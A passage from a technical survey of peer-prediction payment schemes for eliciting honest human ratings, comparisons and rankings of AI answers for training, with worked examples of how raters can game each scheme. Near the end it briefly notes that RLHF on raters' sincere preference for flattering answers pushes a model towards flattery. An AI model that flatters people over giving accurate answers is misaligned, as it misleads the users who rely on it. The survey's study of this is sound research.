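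| Zhang and Chen's scheme | Answer, then prediction after seeing a peer's answer | Prior | 3 | Honesty is an equilibrium |
| Source, target and expert | Answers from two raters, predictions from one | Prior | 3 | Honesty earns the group more than any other equilibrium, apart from relabelling |

### What the extra report costs

A prediction takes more thought than a judgement, and the reward for that extra thought can be tiny. In the running example, a rater who saw "bad" and enters 50% instead of 54% loses only 0.003 from the truth serum's prediction score. Careless predictions matter because they affect what other raters earn for their answers.

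Suppose some raters answer honestly but always type the same prediction, and the others know this. The table shows how many such raters it takes before someone else does better by lying:

| Careless prediction for "good" | Truth serum, very large crowd | Robust serum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% of raters | 67% of raters |
| 99% | 15% of raters | 89% of raters |

Both schemes still work when many raters simply guess 50%. Overconfidence harms the truth serum much more, because its geometric mean heavily weights predictions near zero. If 15% of raters predict 99% for "good", then "bad" looks surprisingly common even to people who saw "good". A single prediction of 100% for "good" pushes the average prediction for "bad" to zero and its information score to infinity. The robust serum shifts a prediction of 99% by only one percentage point, which barely changes the score.

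Raters also have more to predict when there are more possible answers. On a five-point scale, each rater has to predict the share of raters who will choose each of the five answers. The scoring is also hard to explain, and Lehmann reports that most experiments with the serum simply told participants that honesty would maximise their pay.

A designer can save effort by asking fewer people for predictions. Lehmann notes that if raters really had a common prior, the designer could ask just one of them for a prediction. Schoenebeck and Yu's scheme needs predictions from one rater in three, the expert, and they suggest that a learning algorithm could take the expert's place. Qiu and colleagues use a language model in this role. For the target's incentive to work, the algorithm's second prediction must be better than its first. An algorithm that sees only past ratings may fail to improve its prediction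 if, for example, two raters agree about dramas but disagree about comedies. A human expert who has watched the film can allow for that, so Schoenebeck and Yu suggest giving the algorithm the item itself as well as the ratings.

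## Using many tasks in place of knowledge about beliefs

A designer who needs hundreds of AI answers judged doesn't have to ask raters for predictions. When paying for a report on one answer, the designer can take into account how often raters called the other answers "good". *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* treats asking raters about the belief structure as an alternative to giving each of them many similar, independent tasks, where a task means judging one item. Unlike AdaPTS, the schemes below don't make some groups lie during the process.

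### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose paying raters for agreeing on the same task, minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters both judge answer A, the first also judges answer B, and the second also judges answer C. The first rater gains a point if their verdicts on A match and loses a point if the verdicts on B and C match. Since B and C are different answers, matches between them reflect only how often the two raters would give the same verdict by chance.

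In the running example, two honest raters agree with probability 0.73 when rating the same answer and 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 when rating different answers, so they earn 0.73 − 0.625 = 0.105 on average. Raters who always say "good" earn zero because they match every time in both comparisons. Raters who toss a coin also earn zero on average, even if it lands on "good" 75% of the time.

Over a longer batch, each verdict counts once towards a reward and once towards a penalty. A rater who saw "bad" therefore expects

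honest: 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21

lying: 0.54 − 0.75 = −0.21

and one who saw "good" expects 0.07 from honesty and −0.07 from lying. Raters do best to say "good" when they think the peer's chance of saying it is above 0.75, so the cutoff is at the peer's overall frequency of "good". The cutoff adjusts to the strict crowd in the same way, so a single payment rule keeps both crowds honest.

The average payment for honesty depends on the variety of the answers and on how well raters tell them apart:

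2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.105

If 97% of the answers were sound, it would fall to 0.015. The designer therefore has to know some limit on how lopsided the answers are to decide how large the payments should be. In the example, if studying an answer takes a dollar's worth of time, a point has to be worth about $9.50.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. Raters may differ in accuracy, and the designer doesn't need to know how accurate each one is, as long as none of them is wrong more often than right. If there is any chance that each task has a trusted rater who is honest and usually right, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium.

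Raters must not know which tasks the designer will use for the penalty. In the example, an honest peer says "bad" on those tasks only a quarter of the time, so a rater who knew which tasks they were could say "bad" on them and raise the average score from 0.105 to 0.48.

### More than two answers

The subtraction can fail when there are more than two answers. In the earlier example with small and big flaws, two raters give some pairs of reports more often than chance would produce:

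| | Peer reports no flaw | Peer reports a small flaw | Peer reports a big flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater reports no flaw | +0.030 | −0.008 | −0.022 |
| Rater reports a small flaw | −0.008 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Rater reports a big flaw | −0.022 | +0.006 | +0.016 |

Each entry is the probability that two raters give that pair of reports on the same answer, minus the probability that they give it on two different answers. A rater who saw a small flaw does better by reporting a big one, because the probability of matching the peer then exceeds chance by 0.006 instead of 0.002.

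*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows that Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment works for questions with more than two possible answers if a rater who sees one signal is less likely than usual to have a peer who sees any other. A question like whether an animal swims, flies or walks fits this condition. The paper tested the condition on 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave each other's work. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. It often fails for grades because a student who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5, for example, is more likely than usual to have a peer who thinks it deserves 3.

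The paper's alternative, the Correlated Agreement scheme, counts two reports as a match if their entry in the table is positive, so a small flaw and a big flaw match. A rater's expected score is the sum of the entries that count as matches. When raters are honest, this sum includes every positive entry and no negative ones, so no combination of strategies can score higher. A rater who always gives the same report has an expected score of zero, because each row and column of the table adds up to zero. The scheme works with two raters and three tasks, and the designer needs to know only the signs of the table's entries.

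A rater has no reason to distinguish between two signals whose rows have the same signs. In the example, a rater who reports every flaw as big earns as much as an honest one. Five-point grades usually avoid this problem because each grade is positively correlated with itself and its neighbours, so each row has a different pattern of signs. In the course data, about half the questions had no two signals with the same pattern. The paper proves that no scheme of this kind that uses only the signs can do better. For some belief structures with three signals, even a designer who knows the exact entries cannot make honesty pay more than every other strategy.

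A designer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. The paper splits the tasks into two halves and uses the signs estimated from each half to score the other. With n possible answers, the number of tasks needed grows as n³/ε², where ε is again the most that raters can gain over honest reporting. The signs of small entries are hard to estimate. It would take roughly 4,000 tasks to be 98% sure that the 0.006 in the table is positive. Getting that sign wrong changes the average score very little, but it gives raters a reason to report small flaws as big again.

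### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck gave these schemes a common explanation in 2019. They pay raters according to the mutual information between their reports, meaning how much one rater's reports reveal about the other's. The standard measure, due to Claude Shannon, adds up the following over all pairs of reports:

Pr(x, y) × ln( Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) × Pr(y)) )

It is 0.036 for honest raters in the running example and zero if the two raters' reports are independent.

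A rater cannot raise the mutual information by distorting their reports. If one rater says "good" half the time after seeing "bad", their reports contain less information about what they saw, and the mutual information falls to 0.015. The data processing inequality states that if a rater's reports depend only on their own signals and on chance, the reports can't contain more information about the peer's reports than the signals do. Honesty is therefore a best choice whatever strategy the peer uses.

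Any other measure also works if it is zero for independent reports and no rater can raise it by privately distorting their reports. Correlated Agreement's score for honest raters is one such measure. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme covers any finite set of answers and any pattern of dependence between raters' signals.

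The designer sees only a sample of reports, though, and has to turn it into a payment with the right average. The probability of any series of d pairs of reports is a product of d entries from the table of joint probabilities, so the average of a payment based on d tasks is a polynomial of degree at most d in those entries. Shannon's measure contains logarithms and isn't a polynomial, so no payment based on a fixed number of tasks can have an average that matches it exactly. A designer can approximate it with a large number of tasks or estimate it with a language model.

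### The determinant scheme

In 2020 Yuqing Kong found a measure that needs only a few tasks. When there are two possible answers, such as "good" and "bad", two raters judge the same four items, which the designer divides into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both raters call the same item "good" and the other "bad", −1 if each calls a different item "good" and the other "bad", and 0 if either rater gives both items the same verdict. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores.

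The average score of a pair depends on how often each combination of reports occurs on the same item:

| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "good" | 0.615 | 0.135 |
| Rater reports "bad" | 0.135 | 0.115 |

The determinant of this table is 0.615 × 0.115 − 0.135 × 0.135 = 0.0525, and a pair's average score is twice that, 0.105. The two pairs are independent, so the payment averages 0.105² = 0.011. One pair's score alone would reward honesty only if the raters' signals were positively correlated. Multiplying the two pairs' scores squares the determinant, which removes the need for that assumption.

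Distortion cannot help because the rater's strategy multiplies the determinant by x + y − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Here x is the probability that the rater says "good" after seeing "good", and y is the probability that they say "bad" after seeing "bad". A rater who says "good" half the time after seeing "bad" halves the determinant and so receives a quarter of the payment. Swapping the labels multiplies it by −1 and leaves the payment unchanged. With n possible answers, the scheme uses two groups of at least n tasks each and an n-by-n table.

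The payments are rare and noisy. Honest raters in the example earn a point in about 2% of batches, lose a point in 1%, and receive nothing in the other 97%. A point would have to be worth about $360 to cover, on average, $4 of a rater's time per batch.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this scheme, but only if raters are limited to consistent strategies, meaning that each rater chooses one rule in advance and applies it separately to each task. Students and reviewers often see their whole batch before they report, and may adjust their verdicts to avoid failing everyone. Frongillo (2026) proves in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that honesty is still a best choice for such a rater if all the peers use consistent strategies.

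However, honest reporting often scores no better than lying. If a rater saw the same signal on both items in a pair, their average score for that pair is zero whatever they report. In the running example, 86% of batches contain at least one such pair. A rater who saw four good answers and worries about looking careless can call one of them "bad" without lowering their average score.

Honesty can also earn less than lying if the peer's strategy changes from task to task. If the peer always reports good, bad, good, bad, a rater who does the same earns 1 every time, while an honest rater averages zero. In the example, two raters who both follow this pattern earn about 90 times as much as honest raters. Showing each rater the tasks in a different random order, as *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* does, would break such a pattern. Shuffling does not help if raters have finer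 impressions than the answers allow. In that case, Frongillo notes, the determinant scheme generally fails to reward honesty.

### How many tasks a scheme needs

A scheme that assumes nothing about how raters' signals are related needs at least four tasks. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) consider measures that are zero for independent reports and that neither rater can raise by distorting their reports, whatever the belief structure. With three or fewer tasks, the only such measure is always zero. With two possible answers and four or five tasks, the only such measure, up to rescaling, is the squared determinant. This is because every suitable polynomial has the squared determinant, which is of degree four, as a factor. With six or more tasks, there are other measures. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme needs only three tasks because it assumes that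 raters are right more often than wrong.

Aznag and colleagues also make the four-task payment vary less by averaging it over every way of dividing the tasks. After rescaling, the raters receive 8/3 if they both said "good" on two tasks and both said "bad" on the other two. They also receive 8/3 if they disagreed on all four tasks, twice in each direction. They lose 4/3 if each of the four combinations of answers occurred once. In all other cases they receive nothing. If the first three tasks all produce the same combination, the payment is always zero, so the designer can skip the fourth.

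Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient when there are n possible answers, so a five-point scale needs ten tasks. If one rater grades out of five and the other only answers yes or no, every scheme of this kind with a fixed number of tasks pays the first rater zero on average.

Kong also proves that when both raters have the same number of possible answers, every such measure is zero wherever the determinant is zero. In the example with small and big flaws, the three-by-three table has a determinant of zero because the AI's answers distinguish only sound from unsound. Honest raters would therefore earn nothing on average, however large the batch.

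Two other measures each give up one of the requirements. Kong considers the sum of the squared entries in the table of differences from chance. This measure needs four tasks for any number of possible answers, and it protects against raters who relabel or ignore their signals, but not against every distortion. Aznag and colleagues let the number of tasks vary. They use the quadratic rule to measure how much one rater's report improves a forecast of the peer's report. The designer keeps assigning tasks until the rater repeats their first report. The rater gains a point if the peer's reports on the first and last tasks match, and loses a point if the peer's reports on the first two tasks match. This takes n + 1 tasks on average when the rater has n possible answers.

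The next table applies each measure to the example with flaws. Since a designer can rescale any payment, only comparisons within a row matter.

| Measure | Tasks | Both raters honest | One rater calls every flaw big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance | 3 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Correlated Agreement | 3, if the signs are known | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Squared determinant | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared differences | 4 | 0.0024 | 0.0030 |
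| Improvement in a quadratic forecast | 4 on average, with no upper limit | 0.0104 | 0.0067 |
| Shannon's mutual information | No fixed number | 0.020 | 0.014 |

Only the last two penalise the rater who merges the flaws, and both need a variable number of tasks. Aznag and colleagues describe a faster version of the forecast scheme that uses three tasks on average, but its payment can grow with the number of tasks, so a rater can earn more just by avoiding the report that would end the series.

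### Setting the rewards from the reports

Simple agreement pay can also work when there are many tasks. *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* (Kamble, Shah and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme that, like the peer truth serum, pays more for matching on less popular answers. It sets the amounts so that a rater who hasn't looked at the item is roughly indifferent between the answers. Looking at the item makes the rater's own answer seem more popular than before, so the rater expects to earn more by reporting it honestly.

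One way to achieve this is to divide the reward for matching on an answer by the square root of the share of tasks on which two raters both gave that answer. In the running example those shares are 61.5% for "good" and 11.5% for "bad", so the reward for a match is 1.28 on "good" and 2.95 on "bad". A rater who saw "bad" expects 0.46 × 2.95 = 1.36 from saying "bad" and 0.54 × 1.28 = 0.69 from saying "good". Honest raters earn 1.12 on average, whereas each rater would earn 1 if everyone always said "good", because the share for "good" would then be 100%.

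This rule also handles the small and big flaws. It is equivalent to a peer truth serum with expected frequencies of 63%, 22% and 15%, which are close to the frequencies that kept those raters honest earlier. With enough tasks, a designer can calculate suitable frequencies instead of searching for them as AdaPTS does.

The raters don't need a common prior. A rater who thinks the AI system is right nine times in ten also expects the reports, and therefore the rewards, to reflect that. Given that belief, honesty is the rater's best choice, even if the belief is wrong. Kamble and colleagues allow almost any beliefs about how good the items are and how well people judge them, provided that raters accept the general model, in which the items come from one source and raters' mistakes are independent given the item.

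The simplest version of their scheme also assumes that all raters judge in the same way. That may be reasonable for a survey about waiting times, but not for film ratings or essay grades, where some raters are stricter than others. Kamble and colleagues show that a truthful scheme is generally impossible for such mixed groups without further assumptions, but they give one that works for questions with two answers under a mild condition.

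Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, cover raters who state probabilities. Their method uses a peer's report in place of the truth and corrects for the peer's mistakes. In the running example, peers call 10% of sound answers "bad" and 40% of unsound ones "good". Let S be the score that a rater's forecast would earn if a panel found the answer sound, and U its score if the panel found it unsound. The designer pays

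1.2S − 0.2U if the peer says "good"

1.8U − 0.8S if the peer says "bad"

The payment averages 0.9 × (1.2S − 0.2U) + 0.1 × (1.8U − 0.8S) = S if the answer is sound, and U if it is unsound. The rater's expected payment is therefore the same as if it were based on the panel's verdict, even though nobody checks the answer.

The designer can work out the error rates from how often raters agree. In the example, one rater says "good" on 75% of tasks, two raters both say it on 61.5%, and three all say it on 53%. These figures fit the true explanation, but they also fit one in which only 30% of the answers are sound, and raters call 40% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones "good". To choose between them, the designer has to know one bit about the prior: whether more than half of the answers are sound.

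Given this bit of information and enough tasks and raters, honesty is a dominant strategy among consistent strategies. The proof assumes that raters' signals are independent given the truth. In tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, the scores reflected forecasters' real accuracy better than scores from earlier peer-prediction methods did.

### What the tasks have to have in common

The designer needs some version of that one bit to make honesty strictly better than relabelling. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng and colleagues imagine removing the labels from one rater's reports. The designer then sees two kinds of report. The peer says "good" on 82% of the tasks that receive the first kind and on 54% of those that receive the second. If the designer cannot tell from this which kind means "good", no scheme can be strictly truthful, however many tasks it uses. If the designer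 knows that raters' signals are positively correlated, the first kind must mean "good".

They also determine when a designer who pays for each task separately can succeed. The designer can use a map of beliefs that varies with how often peers give each answer, as the cutoff does in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, so two crowds with different frequencies can have different maps. If two crowds have the same frequencies but conflicting beliefs, adding more tasks does not help.

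For some questions, the designer has to ask for more detail than they want. Suppose an answer may contain zero, one or two errors, and the designer wants only each rater's expected number of errors. Zheng and colleagues prove that when there are two raters, their signals are independent given the truth, and the designer is unsure how accurate they are, no rule that pays for each task separately makes reporting this number honestly strictly best. The designer would have to ask each rater for the probability of each number of errors.

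All these schemes assume that the tasks are alike and independent, so that the designer doesn't need to know raters' beliefs. Suppose the designer mixes answers from the usual AI system with an equal number from a weaker one that is right only 15% of the time, and raters can tell which system wrote each answer. Honest raters then say "good" on about 61% of all tasks, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment puts the cutoff at 0.61. This works for the usual system, where a rater expects a peer to say "good" with probability 0.82 after judging an answer good and 0.54 after judging it bad. For the weaker system these probabilities are 0.54 and 0.41, both below the cutoff, so raters do best to call all of its answers "bad". The designer can prevent this by measuring chance agreement separately for each system, but this requires knowing which differences between tasks the raters notice.

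## Eliciting honest comparisons and rankings

Much of the human feedback used to train language models takes the form "answer A is better than answer B". Many-task schemes fit such data badly because they assume that tasks are independent, and comparisons that share an answer are not. If A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C too. But comparisons have a symmetry that a scheme can use in place of knowledge of the raters' beliefs.

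*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that people make different mistakes when they compare two items directly than when they score each one, so scores don't necessarily carry more information, even though two scores imply a comparison. In its experiments, comparisons gave more accurate estimates when they were not too noisy. The paper advises trying both methods first on a few items with known answers.

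The designer can turn comparisons back into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's lead in score. A wins 73% of the time with a one-point lead and 88% of the time with a two-point lead. Training then uses the fitted scores as the reward.

### Why a comparison needs less knowledge

Suppose a rater in the running example reads two answers from the same AI system and finds A good and B bad. A peer will call A good with probability 0.82 and B good with probability 0.54. If the peer has to pick the better answer, and tosses a coin when both seem good or both seem bad, the peer picks A with probability

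0.5 + (0.82 − 0.54)/2 = 0.64

For the strict crowd, whose beliefs are 0.45 and 0.30, the result is 0.575. Paying raters for picking the same answer as a peer therefore keeps both crowds honest, although no single payment for the labels "good" and "bad" could. The designer only has to know which of the two beliefs is higher. The two answers are equally likely before anyone reads them, so agreement pay's cutoff of 0.5 needs no adjustment.

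The designer gives something up in return. Both answers are unsound 9% of the time, and one of them still wins.

The symmetry also disappears if raters expect one answer to be better before reading either. Suppose they know that A comes from a stronger model, which gives the better answer nine times in ten, and that each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. A rater who thinks B is better should still expect a peer to pick A with probability 0.62, so paying for agreement rewards her for lying. The designer should therefore hide which model wrote which answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows people answers from two models known to differ in quality and judges how careful they are by which answer they prefer. A user who recognised the better model could pass that test without reading the answers.

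### Paying for the same order

Chen and colleagues extend agreement pay to whole rankings in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. A rater gains a point for each pair that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair in the opposite order. With three answers and one peer, the payment is

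3 − 2 × (Kendall tau distance)

which is 3, 1, −1 or −3.

Suppose all six orders of answers A, B and C are equally likely to be the true one, and raters' mistakes follow the Mallows model. In this model, each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor, here one half. A rater then finds the true order with probability 8/21, or 38%, and its reverse with probability 1/21.

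One rater's own ranking is A, B, C. Allowing for both raters' mistakes, this rater gives a 0.24 chance that the peer reports the same order, 0.38 that the peer differs on one pair, 0.27 on two pairs and 0.11 on all three. The rater's prospects are:

| Report | Chance of 3 | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least −1 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
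| B, A, C | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| B, C, A | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| C, B, A | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.76 | −0.50 |

The designer doesn't need to know that the factor is one half. Honest answers earn the most for any factor below one, though their advantage shrinks as raters get noisier.

The table also shows that honesty is stochastically dominant, which is a stronger property than having a higher average. This means that, for every possible amount, an honest rater is at least as likely to earn that amount or more as a rater who lies, and for some amount strictly more likely. For example, a crowd worker who needs a score of at least 1 to be rehired has a 62% chance with the honest ranking and 56% after swapping A and B. Anyone who prefers more to less should therefore be honest, however they feel about risk. This payment doesn't need the lottery tickets that Miller and colleagues needed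 to get around risk aversion in ordinary peer prediction.

The proof corrects a false ranking by swapping one pair of neighbours at a time. The table shows these swaps, from the bottom row up, for a rater who reports C, B, A. The first swaps C and B, the second C and A, and the third B and A. Each swap changes the order of only that pair, and a peer is more likely to agree with the corrected order, so every column improves at each step.

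If everyone reported the same order regardless of what they read, they would all earn 3. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers separately for each rater, and rephrasing them, so raters have no common labels to coordinate on. Honesty then earns the highest average among strategies that don't depend on labels, tied only with everyone reversing their rankings.

Shuffling also helps when raters see more than they report. In Frongillo and colleagues' example, the line between "high" and "low" drifted because raters just above it expected their peers to be below it. In a comparison, the line is where two answers seem equally good, and a rater who slightly prefers A expects slightly more than half of their peers to agree. This line could also drift if everyone favoured the answer shown first, but showing the answers in a separate random order to each rater cancels that bias.

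### What the raters' mistakes must look like

Chen and colleagues' central assumption is stochastic order consistency, which means that if any set of impressions puts two answers in their true order, swapping the impressions of those two answers does not make the set more likely. The assumption holds in the Mallows model and in the Thurstone model, where each answer has a hidden quality and each rater perceives that quality plus a normally distributed error. Chen and colleagues also assume that the answers are interchangeable before anyone reads them.

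Errors with extreme outliers can violate the assumption. Suppose one of two answers, A and B, has quality 2 and the other 0, and a rater's impressions are 7 for A and 6 for B. The errors in these impressions follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal. The errors are 5 and 6 if A is better, and 7 and 4 if B is better. The second pair is more likely, so A has only a 47% chance of being better even though it made the better impression.

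Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the assumption fails, there is a situation where no fixed payment of this kind makes it best for a rater to report the order of their impressions. This failure seems mild in the Cauchy case, because the payment rewards the rater for naming B, which is what they should conclude after thinking about it.

### Different raters and partial rankings

Some raters may be noisier than others. A careless peer weakens the incentive to be honest but does not reverse it, as long as the peer is right more often than wrong about each pair.

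The designer can also ask for less than a full ranking, such as the best K answers or tiers like accept, borderline and reject. If raters choose the best of three answers, for example, the payment is 2 for choosing the same one as a peer and −1 otherwise. The designer has to fix the size of each tier. If raters could accept as many answers as they liked, a rater who expected peers to accept nearly everything would again have a reason to accept a bad answer.

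Raters can also rank different subsets of the answers, provided that the peer who scores a rater might also be given any pair that rater ranks. The designer must then score each rater against one randomly chosen peer instead of adding up the scores from several. Suppose the designer added the scores from three peers. One compares A with B and another compares A with C, both without error, while the third compares B with C by tossing a coin. A rater whose honest ranking is A, B, C contradicts both good peers with probability 3/21 by reporting it, but only 2/21 by reporting B, A, C. Honesty still gives the higher average total, but a rater who mainly wants to avoid the lowest total would lie.

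Chen and colleagues tested the payment on simulated rankings of 30 items by 25 raters, and pay for honest rankings dominated, as predicted. In simulations with many items, pay was also more sensitive to a rater's noise, relative to its own variability, than under the other schemes they tried. They also used a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The real rankings generally earned more than altered ones, though not at every threshold, and average pay fell as the researchers scrambled a ranking further. The researchers assumed the survey answers were honest. The scores tracked the quality of a ranking, but nobody received the payments, so the tests don't show how people would respond to them.

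### Linking comparisons of three answers

The Kendall tau payment needs two raters for each pair. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, score a comparison against comparisons of other pairs instead. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater says that A beats B, the payment is

+2 if the others' reports put C between them (A beats C, and C beats B)

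−2 if the three reports form a loop (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A)

0 otherwise

This is Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea of a bonus for one match and a penalty for another. "A beats B" counts as matching "C beats B", which earns a point, and as matching "C beats A", which costs one. (A mismatch reverses the signs.)

The scheme assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. In the Mallows example, raters order neighbouring answers correctly with probability 0.67, and the first and last answers with probability 0.76.

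If a rater prefers A to B, A is probably better than expected and B worse, so C should do better against B than against A. In the example, the rater thinks C will beat B with probability 0.54 and A with probability 0.46. The honest report gains 2 points with probability 0.27 and loses 2 with probability 0.19, for an average of 0.16, while the opposite report averages −0.16. The designer only needs to know that the rater gives C a better chance against B than against A, not the exact probabilities.

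This ordering must hold whichever answer the rater prefers, a condition that *Carrot and Stick* calls uniform dominance. The paper proves that this is the only payment based on three reports that is truthful whenever the condition holds, except for versions that rescale it or add amounts that depend only on the other two reports. If the other two raters use the same rule to answer without looking, the average payment is zero. Honesty therefore earns more than any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy, except the one where everyone reverses their answers.

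Each rater has to judge only one pair. But for every pair in use, the designer needs raters to compare both answers with some third answer, which can require up to six times as many comparisons as the designer originally wanted. The incentive is also weaker relative to the size of the payments. In the example, if raters gain one point for matching a peer on the same pair and lose one for a mismatch, an honest rater earns 0.17 points on average. The linked payment needs amounts twice as large to give about the same average.

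The sushi survey served as a test here too. Among 249 women of similar age and regional background, more than 75% earned a positive average with their real rankings, compared with about half when all reports were random. *Carrot and Stick* uses this group to avoid large differences in taste, but reports that the scheme also worked when the group was selected less strictly.

Uniform dominance can come from sources other than transitivity. Friends tend to share tastes, so a designer who knows who is friends with whom can pay people for giving the same answer as a friend and charge them for giving the same answer as a stranger. In the paper's test, which used data from the music site Last.fm on who listens to Lady Gaga, true answers earned an average payment of 0.37 and random answers earned almost zero. The designer doesn't need to know how strong each friendship is, although the proof for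 this version limits how much the strengths may vary.

### Paying annotators for effort

A designer who knows only the order of two beliefs knows which report pays more, but not how much more. The amount matters when reading takes effort. A rater who doesn't read the answers earns zero on average under both payments, so if reading takes a dollar's worth of time, a point has to be worth at least $2 in the Kendall tau example and $6.30 in the linked one. If raters are noisier than the designer thinks, these amounts are too low.

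Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat effort and honesty together. Their work appeared as a poster at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* in July 2025. In their model, an annotator chooses both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully, and the assumptions about preferences mirror those that companies use when they fit scores to comparisons. They define three properties that a scheme should have:

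- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, which concerns annotators who settle on reports that contain no information.
- ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility, a version of the requirement that honesty be an equilibrium.
- Effort Competitiveness, which concerns how hard annotators work.

Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and "hope to prove" that it can satisfy all three, so the poster does not establish which of them a scheme can satisfy together. The linked payment comes close to the first two, since it pays nothing on average for uninformative reports and makes honesty an equilibrium. Its proofs leave out effort. *Carrot and Stick* suggests that extending them to raters who choose whether or not to work would be manageable, but that finer choices of effort would need further assumptions.

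*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also models a company and an annotator with separate interests, and studies how the company can monitor and motivate the annotator. Some annotators care how the finished model behaves and may exaggerate to influence it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), work on this problem finds a trade-off between removing the reason to exaggerate and the quality of the resulting model.

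### When raters do not share an order

Both schemes fail when raters have opposed tastes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and everyone knows this. A rater who prefers the long answer has a 0.3 chance of matching a random peer by saying so, and a 0.7 chance by lying. *Carrot and Stick* gives the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something cheap and reliable. The designer could compare raters only with others of similar taste, but would need to know which raters share the same taste.

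Whether losing the minority's judgements matters depends on what the comparisons are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators whose judgements carry their own authority. A shared order is a reasonable assumption for the first two roles. But if annotators have authority, a payment that leads the minority to vote with the majority defeats the purpose of asking them.

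Group preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If raters know this, someone who prefers A to B expects −0.67 from the linked payment for saying so and +0.67 for lying, because the honest report tends to complete a cycle. The Kendall tau payment does slightly better. Each of the three rankings earns the same average of 0.33, so raters have no incentive either to lie or to be honest.

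Some raters may have no stable ranking to report, and payments cannot elicit a preference that a rater doesn't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

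Finally, raters can like answers that aren't good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works less well when raters can coordinate on something besides quality, such as ranking papers by the authors' institutions. In the example, raters who all ranked AI answers by length would earn 3 points each time, compared with an average of 0.50 for honest judgement. The linked payment has the same weakness. Rankings by length never form a loop, so raters using them would earn an average of 0.67, compared with 0.16 for honest judgement.

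Raters may also sincerely prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. The payment would then elicit honest reports, as intended, but training on them would still push the model towards flattery. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes the underlying risk, which is that training on human feedback treats preferences and rewards as interchangeable when they are not.

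## Agreement on something other than the truth

Both payment schemes for comparisons pay raters more for ranking AI answers by length than for judging them honestly, and most other schemes have a similar weakness. Even a truthful scheme makes honesty a rater's best choice only if the other raters are honest too.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose the designer in the running example uses the peer truth serum with the true frequencies, 75% "good" and 25% "bad". If c is 1, a match on "good" pays 1.33 and a match on "bad" pays 4. Two honest raters both say "good" about 61.5% of the answers and both say "bad" about 11.5%, so they average

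0.615 × 1.33 + 0.115 × 4 = 1.28

Each rater earns 1.33 every time if everyone always says "good", and 4 if everyone always says "bad". A rater who alone gives the other answer never matches a peer and earns nothing, so both patterns are equilibria.

The quadratic peer-prediction score has the same problem in a milder form. Honest raters average 0.65, while raters who all say "good" score 0.94. Always saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, but raters who do so score only 0.42.

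*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) works out every equilibrium of peer prediction with two possible answers, and there are always between seven and nine. The running example has seven under the quadratic rule. Besides honesty and the two constant answers, raters can ignore what they saw and say "good" 68% of the time, or they can follow their signals only partly. For example, everyone who saw "good" might say so, while those who saw "bad" say "good" 30% of the time. This equilibrium pays 0.71, also more than honesty, but it is unstable. Raters who saw "bad" are indifferent between the two answers, and if slightly more of their peers said "good", they would all do better by saying it too.

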